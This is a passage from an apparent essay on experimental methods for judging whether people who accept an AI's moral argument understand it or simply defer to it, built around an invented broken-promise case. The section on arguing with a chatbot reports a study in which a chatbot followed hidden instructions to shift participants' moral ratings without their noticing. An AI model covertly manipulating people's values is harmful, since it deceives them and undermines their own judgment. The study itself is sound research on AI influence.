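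There is some justification for the stricter rule. Of the 22 people who said the siblings had done nothing wrong, 12 had agreed with a principle that should have led them to condemn the act, so agreeing with a principle doesn't reliably show what someone's verdict is based on. However, the rule also counts people as lacking a reason if they recognise it but can't volunteer it, and philosophers disagree about whether such people understand. The stricter rule may therefore overcount with eight cases in 110, though the looser rule may still undercount with one in 53.

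The disagreement would matter less for the laptop example if dumbfounding occurred only with taboos. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* suggests that it may be far less common outside cases of disgust and impurity. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested some more ordinary cases, mostly on people from the Middle East and North Africa. In one, a man promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, but he doesn't. After reading arguments in his defence, only 22 people said that he had done wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason, the lowest rate of any case in the study.

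That was mainly because most people thought he had done nothing wrong. Only 66 still condemned him, and the 22 were a third of them. Among those who condemned pushing someone off the footbridge, it was 48 out of 174, or 28 per cent. So even a broken promise, which seems easy to discuss, can leave people who disapprove of it with nothing to say. However, these people had just read three arguments against their view, and some may have thought their reasons no longer counted.

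To avoid creating that impression, researchers who want reconstructions should not argue with participants at this stage, and should tell them they may give reasons they think are obvious. They should also ask people to expand on very short answers. In Royzman's interviews, six students began with statements such as "It's immoral", and all six gave a coherent rule when the interviewer asked them to say more. A participant who says "You just don't do that to family" might likewise go on to give a decent explanation of what the seller owes. The verdict-only group should get the same prompts, or the extra help would make the argument look more effective.

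### Understanding without the words

Some people may understand more than they can say, even with patient prompting. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, studied three principles that guide people's judgments. When people justified their verdicts, they generally mentioned that harming someone by acting is worse than harming by failing to act, and that physical contact makes a harm worse. They did not generally mention the third, that harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming them as a side effect, even though their judgments followed it.

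Someone could treat the laptop's two exceptions in the same way. She might see at once that the seller may take the higher offer if the uncle agrees, without having thought of the uncle as holding a claim he can give up. If she couldn't explain the verdict, Sliwa and the anti-intellectualists could still credit her with understanding, but Hills wouldn't. Dishaw notes that the common view of moral understanding, as understanding why an act is right or wrong, doesn't itself require people to put the reason into words.

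Cushman's result shows that the principles people state don't fully reveal the ones they use, so an experimenter who marks only stated principles may underrate some participants. It doesn't settle the matter in Sliwa's favour, though, because people can respond to a distinction without any idea why it matters, as Dana does when she avoids eating intelligent animals.

A simple change is to accept examples in place of principles. "If I'd promised you my bike and then sold it to someone else, you'd be furious, and you'd be right" deserves the first point, though it never mentions a claim or an obligation. Researchers could also let people speak instead of type. They should try to limit distraction too, since McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, found that extra mental work can make people less likely to offer reasons.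 Many online participants are presumably doing something else while they answer.

Researchers should ask about exceptions separately, because people explaining why something is wrong don't usually say when it would be fine. After the open question, they can ask everyone, "Could anything have made it all right to sell to the online buyer?" The verdict-only group will think of some exceptions too, so the raters should keep these answers separate from the unprompted ones and compare the groups again.

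A multiple-choice list of reasons would help inarticulate people even more, but it would also help everyone else pass. Anyone who had read the AI's argument could recognise the right option, and Pat would choose the surfing competition. A person who still can't explain the verdict after fair prompting may be deferring, or may understand it in a way she can't express. Researchers should therefore see how she judges some new cases before they group her with Eleanor.

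## Asking people to judge new cases

Some people can use an argument that they can't put into words. Researchers can test for this by describing new situations to a participant and asking her whether each act is wrong or permitted. She answers with a click, so her result doesn't depend on how well she writes. She also can't answer from memory, because the AI never discussed these situations. She has to see which features of the laptop case the argument depends on. If she thinks the seller's fault was letting down a relative, she will misjudge a case in which the promise was made to a stranger.

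### Choosing the cases

Badly chosen cases would spoil the test. Suppose that in every new case someone broke a promise to a relative for a little more money. A participant could call all of these acts wrong simply because they reminded her of the laptop. Researchers should therefore vary two things separately: whether the argument applies to a case, and whether the case looks like the original. Two cases of each kind make eight. These are invented, like the argument itself:

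| | Looks like the laptop case | Looks different |
|---|---|---|
| **The argument applies** | **1.** A woman promises her cousin an old phone for $80, then sells it online for $120. **2.** The seller takes the online buyer's $300 without asking the uncle, who would probably understand. | **3.** A man promises a stranger that he will watch her bicycle while she is in a shop, then wanders off for coffee with a friend. **4.** A student promises to check a classmate's essay the night before it is due, then goes to the cinema instead. |
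| **The argument does not apply** | **5.** The uncle tells the seller to take the higher offer, and the seller does. **6.** The seller takes the higher offer because the extra $100 is the only way to pay for medicine that the seller's baby urgently needs. | **7.** A singer and a café owner discuss a fee for Saturday night but promise nothing, and the singer takes a job elsewhere. **8.** A man promises to help a colleague move a sofa, but takes his injured daughter to hospital instead. |

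The four acts in the top row all break a promise when neither exception applies. In the bottom row, the uncle has released the seller in case 5, keeping the promise would do far too much harm in cases 6 and 8, and nobody has promised anything in case 7. People will probably misjudge case 2 most often, because they have to distinguish expecting forgiveness from being released.

The bottom row needs careful wording, since an act can be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with promises. The argument gives no reason against the singer in case 7 taking the other job, but it doesn't show that taking it is permissible. If the café owner had turned away other performers after talking with the singer, a thoughtful participant might call the singer's behaviour wrong and be marked wrong under the answer key. Researchers should remove complications like this, then try the cases on a few people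 and ask for their reasons.

Researchers need a different question to test Hills's sixth ability, which is giving the right reason for a new verdict. They could tell participants that it is wrong to leave the bicycle and ask them why, though this again favours people who are good with words.

### Working out a score

A participant's score is the share of cases 1 to 4 that she calls wrong, minus the share of cases 5 to 8 that she calls wrong. The first share measures how often she extends the verdict when she should, and the second how often she extends it when she shouldn't.

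Suppose one endorser condemns all of the first four acts but also thinks it wrong to take the higher offer to pay for the medicine. Her score is 4/4 − 1/4 = 0.75. Another endorser condemns everything that looks like the laptop case and nothing else. He correctly condemns cases 1 and 2 but wrongly condemns cases 5 and 6, so he scores 2/4 − 2/4 = 0. He has answered half of the questions correctly, but he could expect to do as well by tossing a coin. Someone who condemned all eight acts would also score 0.

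With only eight cases, a person can score well by luck. Someone who tossed a coin for each case would score 0.5 or more about one time in seven, and 0.75 or more about one time in 28. Sixteen cases would give a steadier score, if participants were willing to judge that many.

Prior intuitions are a bigger problem than luck, since most people already know that a promise lapses when the other person releases you from it. As with the reconstructions, researchers should subtract the verdict-only group's average. If people who read the argument average 0.70 and the verdict-only group averages 0.55, the argument has added 0.15. The endorser who scored 0.75 may have had nearly all of her ability before she read the argument.

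Researchers can check which cases produce the difference. Suppose 75 per cent of the people who read the argument condemn the sale in case 2, against 45 per cent of the verdict-only group. That case alone accounts for half of the 0.15 difference. If everyone in both groups excuses the man who goes to hospital in case 8, that case provides no information about the argument, and researchers should replace it with a harder one.

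### Applying the argument and predicting the AI

Researchers could ask the participant whether it is wrong to leave the bicycle or ask her what the AI would say, but these questions test different things.

Computer scientists have long studied the second question because they want to know whether explanations help people understand how a system behaves. They call a system "simulatable" if a person can predict its output for new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe two tests of this that Doshi-Velez and Kim outlined in 2017. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and predict the output for a changed version of the input. The eight cases are much like counterfactual simulation.

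Hase and Bansal ran both tests with 32 undergraduates. One system classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another estimated whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly improved the students' predictions, and each did so in only part of the experiment. The students' ratings of an explanation didn't seem to predict how much it helped them.

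They balanced the items the system got right against those it got wrong, a precaution that a moral test also needs. Otherwise, a student could have done well by working out the true answer and assuming that the system would agree. Similarly, a participant who has never thought about the AI's argument can often predict its verdict on a broken promise by judging the case herself.

Later studies mostly examine language models that explain their answers in prose. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether dolphins swim. The model answers "yes" and explains that all aquatic animals swim, so the user would expect it to say that starfish swim too. If the model says they don't, her prediction is wrong, and researchers in this field would blame the explanation. But she drew the right conclusion from the reason the model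 gave, so a test of understanding should give her full credit.

People often predict a model's answers poorly even after reading its explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to guess how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions, and told them not to give their own opinions. The volunteers guessed once after seeing the model's answer to a related question, and again after reading its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a gain of 14 correct guesses out of 700 that may be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

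The volunteers did worst when the new question reversed an assumption behind the old one. They got 36 per cent of these questions right before the explanation and 40 per cent after it, while random guessing would have got about 50 per cent right. Some complained that the explanation hadn't dealt with the changed condition. The explanations seemed to help most when they stated a criterion that people could match to the new question.

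That suggests interpreting the laptop test with caution. The invented argument includes its two exceptions, so a careful reader can work out what to say about the medicine. The advice in favour of the uncle that GPT-4o wrote for Landes and colleagues included none. If people who endorse advice like that do badly on cases 5 and 6, the cause may be the advice itself.

A bad explanation can also do harm. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used AI models in place of human predictors and tested explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, so they misled the stronger predictors, though they helped the weaker ones.

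Nearly all of this work is about predicting what the system will say. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) observed that few studies had tested whether explanations help people find the correct answer themselves. Such studies would be more relevant to moral understanding. Eleanor might notice over several conversations that a chatbot is strict about promises, and correctly predict that it will condemn the man who leaves the bicycle, without knowing why promises matter. Ruth might see exactly what the chatbot's argument implies and still predict its verdicts badly, because it doesn't apply its own reasons consistently.

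So researchers should ask participants for their own verdicts, the opposite of Hong and Roth's instruction. They could still have each person guess before seeing the explanation, as that study did, to get an individual baseline. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two steps. In the laptop experiment, however, judging all eight cases beforehand would alert people to the exceptions before the AI had mentioned them. Researchers could measure this effect by having a separate group judge the cases both before and after the argument.

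### Whether moral reasoning carries over

There is little direct evidence that people who accept an argument about one moral case apply it to others. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, people judged the same dilemma the advice was about, so we don't know whether advice to keep the promise about the laptop would have changed anyone's verdict on the used car.

There is better evidence that people reason in the opposite direction, from a case to a principle. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) had some participants judge whether to take one person's organs to save five dying patients, which nearly everyone thinks is wrong. The others judged an unrelated story. All participants then rated the principle that when lives are at stake, one should save as many as possible by "whatever means necessary", which most people strongly endorse.

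Those who had just judged the transplant agreed less with the principle, by 0.79 standard deviations. About six hours later the gap was still 0.59, although only 67 of the original 195 came back for the second session. In a second experiment, some participants didn't see the principle until the later session, and those who had read about the transplant still agreed with it less. A randomly chosen person who had read the other story would rate the principle higher than a randomly chosen person from this group about 67 per cent of the time. People seem to have connected the case with the principle without anyone pointing out the conflict.

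Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not have taken "whatever means necessary" in the principle to include killing an innocent person. For those people, the transplant case may have clarified what the principle meant without changing any moral belief.

They also mention research on problem solving which found that people facing a new problem rarely recall a relevant earlier one, even after a short delay, unless the two look alike. An endorser may therefore fail on the bicycle case because nothing about it reminded her of the laptop. She might apply the argument well if somebody told her to think back to it.

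People can apply a way of reasoning to a new case, just as they can apply a belief. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) report seven experiments with more than 6,000 people in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*. The veil of ignorance is the philosopher John Rawls's idea that we can find fair principles by imagining that we don't know our own place in society. In one experiment, participants imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people in the footbridge dilemma, where pushing one man to his death saves five others, and said what they would want for themselves. They would have five chances in six of living if the man was pushed, and one in six otherwise. When they then judged the ordinary dilemma, they were more likely to approve of pushing than people who hadn't done the exercise.

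Practice with probabilities doesn't seem to explain this. In an experiment about a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians by sacrificing its passenger, a comparison group did the same exercise but imagined a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. They were less favourable to sacrificing the passenger than people who had imagined an equal chance of being each person. So Huang and colleagues have some reason to say that impartial thinking made the difference. But their basic design uses the same dilemma in both stages, so people don't have to extend the reasoning nearly as far as they would from a case about a laptop to one about a bicycle.

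### Rejecting what follows from the argument

Horne's participants also show why a low score can be misleading. A grader applying the principle they endorsed would have marked their verdicts about the transplant wrong. But they had apparently noticed a real conflict and responded by trusting the principle less, as philosophers often do when they find a counterexample. An endorser who understands the AI's argument might respond the same way to one of the eight cases.

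Suppose two participants say that the seller in case 2 may take the $300 without asking. One believes that an understanding uncle has, in effect, released the seller. The other, Owen, knows that the uncle hasn't released anyone, but he thinks you needn't ask for permission you would certainly get, so he now thinks the argument is too strict. Both lose a quarter of a point for their answer, although only Owen has understood the argument.

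Follow-up questions can separate them. After a participant has judged all eight cases, researchers can return to any she got wrong, along with a few she got right, and ask what the AI's argument implies about each. They shouldn't ask this earlier, because the question would prompt her to use the argument. The choices should include "the argument doesn't settle it". *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a study of simulatability, similarly allows for cases in which a person can't infer the answer from the explanation.

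For a case in the top row, the replies point to different conclusions:

| Participant's own verdict | What she thinks the argument implies | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | She can apply the argument and agrees with the result |
| Permitted | Wrong | She sees the implication and rejects it |
| Permitted | Not wrong, or doesn't settle it | She has missed the implication |
| Wrong | Not wrong, or doesn't settle it | She has some other reason for her verdict |

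People who miss an implication should get a second chance with the argument back on the screen. If they now see that it covers the bicycle, they had probably forgotten the argument or not thought to use it. If they still don't see this, they more likely didn't understand it.

Owen belongs in the second row, and the next step is to ask him how case 2 differs from the original sale. He might say, "If I know he'd say yes, asking is just a formality." This gives a reason that would apply to other promises too. A participant who says "It just feels different" may also have noticed something important, but she hasn't yet shown what. Researchers should also ask Owen again for his verdict on the laptop. If he decides the uncle would have agreed in the original case too, he may no longer think the sale was wrong. He would then have stopped being an endorser because he took the argument seriously.

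Owen's distinction could be an after-the-fact justification, since he has just learned that his answers seem inconsistent, and people can quickly invent a plausible difference between two cases. Researchers can check by writing two more cases that should get different verdicts under his revised principle. In one, a man has promised his brother a spare concert ticket but sells it without asking, knowing that the brother no longer likes the band and would gladly give it up. In the other, the brother still wants to go and would refuse if asked, but would forgive the sale afterwards. If Owen has really revised his principle, he should allow the first sale and condemn the second. If he only wanted to escape the inconsistency, he is more likely to judge the two sales alike.

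## Asking people to answer objections

A participant can judge all eight new cases correctly and still have only a vague idea of how the argument works. She may see that the seller can take the higher offer if the uncle agrees, but not know whether it matters that the uncle never spent any money in the expectation of getting the laptop. Asking her to answer objections tests this, because to answer them well she has to know what each premise contributes and what would defeat it.

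This test should come after the explanations and the new cases, since objections reveal parts of the argument. The verdict-only group takes it too, so each objection has to make sense to people who never read the AI's reasons. After each objection, researchers can ask everyone, "What difference does this make to the case against selling, if any, and why?"

### Four objections to the laptop argument

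| Objection | What it hits | Good answers |
|---|---|---|
| **No loss.** "The uncle lost nothing by relying on the promise. He hadn't spent any money or passed up another laptop, so the seller doesn't owe him anything." | The premise that the promise gave the uncle a claim | "You owe people what you promise them, whether or not they've acted on it," or "If you only owe people who have lost out, he has no claim" |
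| **Compensation.** "Even if the seller owes the uncle the laptop, it isn't wrong to sell it to someone else and give him $50 for his trouble." | The step from the claim to the verdict | "The uncle would have to agree to take the $50 instead," or "True, owing him the laptop doesn't rule out paying him off" |
| **Fair price.** "$300 is a perfectly fair price for that laptop." | Nothing | "Nobody said the price was unfair. The seller still owes it to the uncle" |
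| **No promise.** "The seller never promised. The seller only said 'maybe'." | The premise on which the rest depends | "Then the uncle has no claim, and this gives us no reason not to sell" |

Sensible people will disagree about the no-loss objection, so the key accepts opposite answers to it. A sharp participant might also argue that if the uncle would lose so little, perhaps missing out on $100 is "far more serious" by comparison, and the second exception applies. Raters should give credit for this, because it is another way the objection could weaken the argument.

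The fair-price objection is irrelevant, but it has to sound relevant or everyone will dismiss it. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, GPT-4o began its advice in favor of the selfish option with much the same point, calling the online offer "a fair market opportunity".

The objection that no promise was made contradicts the story that participants read, so researchers should introduce it with "Suppose it turned out that". They are asking only how this would affect the argument, not whether the participant would give up the verdict, since she may have other reasons for it.

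### Scoring replies and concessions

A reply earns one point if it identifies which part of the argument the objection undermines, or recognises that it undermines none, and draws the right conclusion about the argument. Agreeing with the objection doesn't affect the score, so a participant can pass with a reasoned concession. A stubborn defence earns no point, because people can defend almost anything after the fact. In the clipboard experiment by Hall and colleagues, people defended opinions they had never held.

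Here are the replies of two invented participants, both of whom accepted the AI's verdict after reading its argument:

| Objection | Nadia | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | "I'd assumed the promise was enough by itself. If he has to have lost something first, the seller doesn't owe him the laptop. I honestly don't know now." | "It's still wrong. The AI must have considered that." |
| Compensation | "That's up to the uncle. The seller can't just decide that fifty dollars will do." | "No, you can't do that. It's wrong." |
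| Fair price | "I'm sure it is, but the price was never the problem." | "That makes no difference. The AI said a better offer doesn't cancel the claim." |
| No promise | "Then there's nothing to keep, and the seller can sell it to anyone." | "It would still be wrong. It was a good argument." |
| **Score** | **4** | **1** |

Nadia gets full marks even though she has lost some confidence in the verdict. Martin never wavers, and a researcher who recorded only whether people stood by the verdict would probably have picked him as the one who understood it. He gets one point, for giving the right premise in response to the fair-price objection. Crediting the AI with that premise doesn't affect this score.

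Martin could have kept the verdict and earned the last point by saying that the AI's argument fails without a promise, but that the seller had still raised the uncle's hopes. This would have given a new reason for the verdict and shown that he knew the old one no longer held.

Some replies are too short to score. "A promise is a promise", in reply to the no-loss objection, might mean that promises bind people even when nobody has relied on them, or it might just be a saying. As with the explanations, interviewers should ask the same neutral "Why?" after every short reply, even one that sounds right. Someone who answers "Good point, maybe it's fine then" to all four objections will be right about the missing promise, but only because she would have agreed with any objection.

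### Verbal signs of deference

While scoring the replies, raters can separately note anything that suggests a participant is relying on the AI. Martin's "The AI must have considered that" is the clearest example. Others are asking what the AI said about the objection before trying to answer it, repeating the AI's sentences where they don't fit, and giving way to every objection, however weak. A person who took the verdict on trust has no reasons of her own for answering an objection, so she may trust the objector instead.

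None of these signs is conclusive. People can reasonably assume that an adviser has considered a problem, as when a patient reads about a side effect and assumes that her doctor knew of it. But she is then relying on the doctor, at least on that point. And someone who gives way to every objection may only be polite.

The absence of such remarks is even weaker evidence. Colin, who understands the chatbot's argument about his daughter's messages but accepts its verdict on trust, could answer every objection without mentioning the chatbot.

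### How often people give way

People usually keep their moral decisions after seeing reasons against them. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), participants chose between two options in moral dilemmas and then considered reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. Reasons against the choice changed slightly more minds than reasons for it, but whichever reasons participants saw, they were more likely to keep their decision than to change it. Their final decision depended much more on their first decision than on the reasons.

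In the trolley experiment by Tamura and colleagues, about a third of the participants reversed their verdict after ChatGPT argued against it. That seems high by comparison, but the experiment may have put more pressure on people. An experimenter reminded each participant of their verdict, played a recording of ChatGPT producing a case against it from five perspectives, and asked them to read the case aloud. People's general trust in AI did not predict whether they reversed their verdict.

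Pollsters get similar figures without any AI. *Taking Another Look at Counterarguments* (Marshall, 2018) collected 287 questions from American surveys in which people gave an opinion and then heard something that might change it. In one, 43 per cent of those who opposed making all private health plans cover maternity care abandoned that view when told that some people who needed such cover might otherwise be unable to afford it. The share who abandoned their view averaged 38 per cent across all the questions and ranged from 2 to 86 per cent.

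That average includes people who moved only to "don't know" or refused to answer, whereas Tamura's participants had to switch sides to be counted. The surveys also differed in that they asked about public policy. Still, a third of people changing their answer is not by itself a sign that an AI has special influence over them.

Giving way to an objection doesn't show that a person has learned something, either. *The Limits of Deliberative Discussion* describes an experiment, within a large French survey, in which people heard a single argument about a policy. The argument led at least as many people to positions that clashed with their general political outlook as to positions that fitted it.

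### Arguing with a chatbot

Unlike the studies described so far, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) allowed people to argue back. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if they had rated an act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. They discussed four other acts with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics.

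When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7, although only 26 people had rated any acts low enough to be included and came back. Ratings barely changed after the neutral conversations.

The chatbot may not have caused all of this change. It always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people rate the same thing twice. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because their average rating started near the middle, where upward and downward drift would cancel out. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled this explanation out, and drift alone seems unlikely to produce a rise of more than a point within one session.

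*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) points out that a short-lived change in people's moral views is hard to distinguish from "public compliance", in which people adjust their answers to avoid conflict but privately keep their old view. A change that lasts two weeks is less likely to be politeness. The chatbot was trying to persuade people who hadn't asked for its advice, but the results offer some evidence of how long an AI can influence a moral view. They don't show that anyone understood the chatbot's reasons, because trust in what it said can also last two weeks.

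Participants rated the two chatbots equally convincing, though one had not argued about morality. Teng and colleagues infer that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them. This is another reason not to rely on people's own accounts of what influenced them.

Teng and colleagues analysed people's ratings but not their replies to the chatbot. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) scored how well people supported their claims with reasons or qualifications in group discussions of moral questions. The average score was 0.76 in groups without an AI, 0.77 in groups with an AI teammate that disagreed with people, and 0.86 in groups with a supportive one. Objections may therefore not bring out people's best reasoning unless the interviewer raises them in a friendly way.

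### What resistance can mean

When a participant rejects every objection, her refusal alone doesn't show why. She may know exactly why each one fails, she may be committed to keeping promises and unwilling to reconsider, or she may be too proud to back down in front of an interviewer.

Stanley and colleagues attribute much of the resistance they found to bias, because participants rated the reasons for their own side more highly. But people who had chosen a side by weighing the reasons would presumably do that too, since they chose it because they thought its reasons were better. The pattern did hold whatever method participants said they had used to decide, which gives some support to the bias explanation.

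We learn more by comparing a person's replies to strong and weak objections. Someone who understands the argument should easily dismiss the fair-price objection but recognize that the missing promise matters. Someone defending the verdict out of pride would resist both. Commitment is harder to identify, and it isn't necessarily a fault. A participant might say, "I can't answer that, but I still think you should keep your word." People often keep a view while they look for an answer to an objection, and if she sees which part of the argument the objection challenges, she understands the argument.

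Researchers can also avoid provoking resistance by asking for the verdict less often. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* hypothesizes that people who have stated an opinion feel pressure to be consistent when they hear the same question again. In their experiments on moral dumbfounding, McHugh and colleagues asked people after each of three counterarguments whether they still thought the act was wrong. For the laptop, it would be better to ask for the verdict once, after the last objection.

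A participant who drops the verdict after four objections might have dropped it without them. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* found that people often changed their verdicts between sessions and changed them again later, and that few of the changes came from people who said they had thought more about the case or discussed it.

### Debating skill, education and the interviewer

Some people are better at arguing than others. In Tamura's experiment, older participants who gave in to ChatGPT on the footbridge dilemma scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who didn't. They may have found ChatGPT's case more convincing, or had more trouble keeping their own reasons in mind while reading it. A French survey on climate policy, *Anxiety, Sophistication, and Resistance to Persuasion*, likewise found that more sophisticated people were harder to persuade.

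Training matters too. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) found that philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition. A participant who has studied philosophy may be used to setting her first reaction aside and asking what an objection threatens, whatever the subject.

Other people concede because an interviewer seems to want them to. In Marshall's surveys, each counterargument a person had already heard raised the rate of switching by about 4 percentage points. If the same happened here, people would concede to the fourth objection about 12 percentage points more often than to the first, whatever its merits. Researchers should therefore vary the order of the objections and tell people that some are weak. They could also present the objections in writing, as comments from other participants.

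Another remedy is to give each participant objections to an unrelated argument. The argument could be that a town should close its high street to cars on Saturdays, because the shops would get more customers and drivers have another way round. Someone might object that shoppers would stay away if they couldn't park, or that what suits the shops may not suit the residents. An irrelevant objection would be that the street is two hundred years old, and a fatal one would be that there is no other way round. Researchers shouldn't name a source for this argument, and they should give it to half of the participants before the laptop objections and to the other half after.

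This baseline is most useful for interpreting low scores. If Martin scores 4 on the high street question and 1 on the laptop case, he can handle objections, so he probably hasn't grasped the AI's argument. If he also gives way when somebody mentions the age of the street, he may give way to any objector. But researchers shouldn't subtract one score from the other, because a skilled debater who scores 4 on both would get zero despite having shown that she knows how the laptop argument works. Someone who scores 1 on both may understand the argument but be bad at this kind of exercise, so her verdicts on the new cases are a better guide to what she understands.

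## Finding out what the acceptance rests on

Someone could explain the AI's argument about the laptop, judge all eight new cases correctly and answer every objection, yet still agree only because the AI said so. Colin, who trusts the chatbot about his daughter's messages, would probably do well on all of these tests. They measure how well people can use reasons, and he can use the AI's reasons well even though they have never persuaded him.

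The same gap exists for non-moral beliefs. Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* describes two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well in their papers and exams for an epistemology course. Both believe they will get an A, Anna because of her results and Barry because he hopes so. If you asked Barry why he expected an A, he might well mention his results, and you couldn't tell his answer from Anna's. But if the university announced that it had mixed up the exam scripts, Anna would start to worry, while Barry would go on hoping.

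On the account Bondy calls dispositional, this difference is why Anna's belief, and not Barry's, rests on the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more exact account by Kevin McCain. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second in a regular way, leaving aside any backup causes. A belief rests on a set of reasons if each of them directly causes it and if together they would sustain it without its other direct causes. Researchers can test a moral verdict in a similar way by removing one of its supports, leaving the others in place, and asking for the verdict again.

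### Withdrawing the source or a premise

Researchers withdraw a support only after people have accepted the verdict, whereas Landes and colleagues varied the adviser beforehand. To measure small changes, researchers can combine each person's verdict and confidence into one score from 0 (certain that selling to the online buyer is permitted) to 100 (certain that it is wrong), with 50 meaning "not sure".

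To withdraw the source, they put the AI's argument back on the screen with this message:

> We chose this verdict by tossing a coin between "wrong" and "permitted", and then told the AI to write the best case it could for the side that won.

The uncle's claim and the two exceptions have not changed. Someone who accepted the verdict because of them has some reason to reread the argument, since a case written to order may leave out whatever counts against it, but she has little reason to change her mind. Someone who agreed because she believed a clever system had thought about the question no longer has that reason to agree.

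To withdraw a premise, researchers correct the story instead:

> The description you read contained a mistake. The seller never promised the uncle the laptop, and had only said "maybe".

A deferential person might also change her mind at this point, because the AI was judging a case that turns out not to have happened. To prevent this, researchers can add that the AI has seen the correction and still says it would be wrong to sell, without giving new reasons. The AI's verdict then remains without the premise that supported it. Some people will think less of an AI that ignores such a correction, so this doesn't perfectly separate reliance on the premise from reliance on the AI.

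Suppose that Gwen and Leo, two invented endorsers, both started at 50 and rose to 70 after reading the argument. Suppose too that researchers could restore the first support before withdrawing the second:

| | Before the advice | After the advice | Source withdrawn | Premise withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gwen** | 50 | 70 | 54 (falls 16) | 67 (falls 3) |
| **Leo** | 50 | 70 | 67 (falls 3) | 52 (falls 18) |

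Gwen and Leo both rose 20 points after the AI's advice, so a researcher who measured only that change would have called them identical. Gwen loses 80 per cent of her rise when the source is removed and 15 per cent when the premise about the promise is removed, so her acceptance rests mostly on the AI's word. Leo loses 15 per cent of his rise when the source is removed and 90 per cent when the premise is removed, so his acceptance rests mostly on the promise.

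The small falls matter as much as the large ones. If Leo were simply stubborn, he would have stayed near 70 both times, and someone eager to please the researchers would have dropped both times. A 3-point fall may just be drift, so researchers also need a comparison group that answers again with nothing withdrawn.

Many people will fall somewhere between Gwen and Leo. It then helps to know what happens when both supports go:

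| Source goes | Premise goes | Both go | What the acceptance probably rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 10 | Falls 10 | Falls 20 | Trust and reasons, each contributing about half |
| Falls 17 | Falls 17 | Falls 20 | Trust and reasons together, with neither much use alone |
| Falls 2 | Falls 2 | Falls 18 | Trust or reasons, either of which would be enough |
| Falls 2 | Falls 2 | Falls 2 | Something else, such as reasons of her own |

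In the third row, neither withdrawal alone would reveal that the person relied on anything the researchers took away.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Belief perseverance could also explain the last row: people sometimes keep a belief after losing everything that supported it. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and heard that they had done well or badly. The experimenters then revealed that they had fixed the results in advance, at random, but participants still thought of themselves as good or bad at the task.

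Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, found that this happens with more general beliefs too, and that explaining a belief strengthens the effect. They gave Stanford students case studies of two firefighters, one successful and one not. The successful one preferred taking risks in half of the booklets and caution in the other half. Some students then explained the pattern in writing. Most later learned that the experimenters had made up both cases.

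At the end, students estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in five new situations. Among those who still thought the cases were real, the two versions of the booklet produced estimates about 81 percentage points apart. The gap was 36 points among students who had learned they were not, and 68 points among those who had first written an explanation. Each of the six groups had only ten students, but the effect of explaining was statistically reliable.

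The students understood what the experimenters had told them but still thought the pattern they had seen was the true one. Several worried that the experiment would fail because nobody could believe the opposite. Anderson and colleagues suggest that once someone has thought of an explanation, it keeps making the belief seem likely without the original evidence. People can easily imagine a brave firefighter running into a burning building while a timid one stands outside or, just as easily, a careful one surviving while a reckless one gets people killed.

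This is a serious problem for the laptop experiment if the other tests come first. By then participants have explained the verdict, perhaps twice, and defended it against four objections. Even Eleanor, who began by taking the AI's word, might stay near 70 when she heard about the coin. So researchers should withdraw a support from a random half of the endorsers straight after they accept the verdict, and from the rest only after the other tests. A smaller fall in the second group would suggest that explaining and defending the verdict had entrenched it or given people new reasons for it.

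Withdrawing a premise also helps test for perseverance, which should make people keep a verdict after either kind of withdrawal. Leo's 18-point fall after the premise was withdrawn is good evidence that he wasn't clinging to the verdict when he ignored the coin.

Someone who keeps her view need not be making a mistake. Anderson and colleagues point out that even bad evidence can lead a person to notice a plausible mechanism or recall good evidence she had neglected. The case for keeping the laptop verdict is stronger, because the promise is as good a reason after the coin toss as before it, whereas the firefighter cases were worthless once students knew they were invented.

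### Reasons that arrive later

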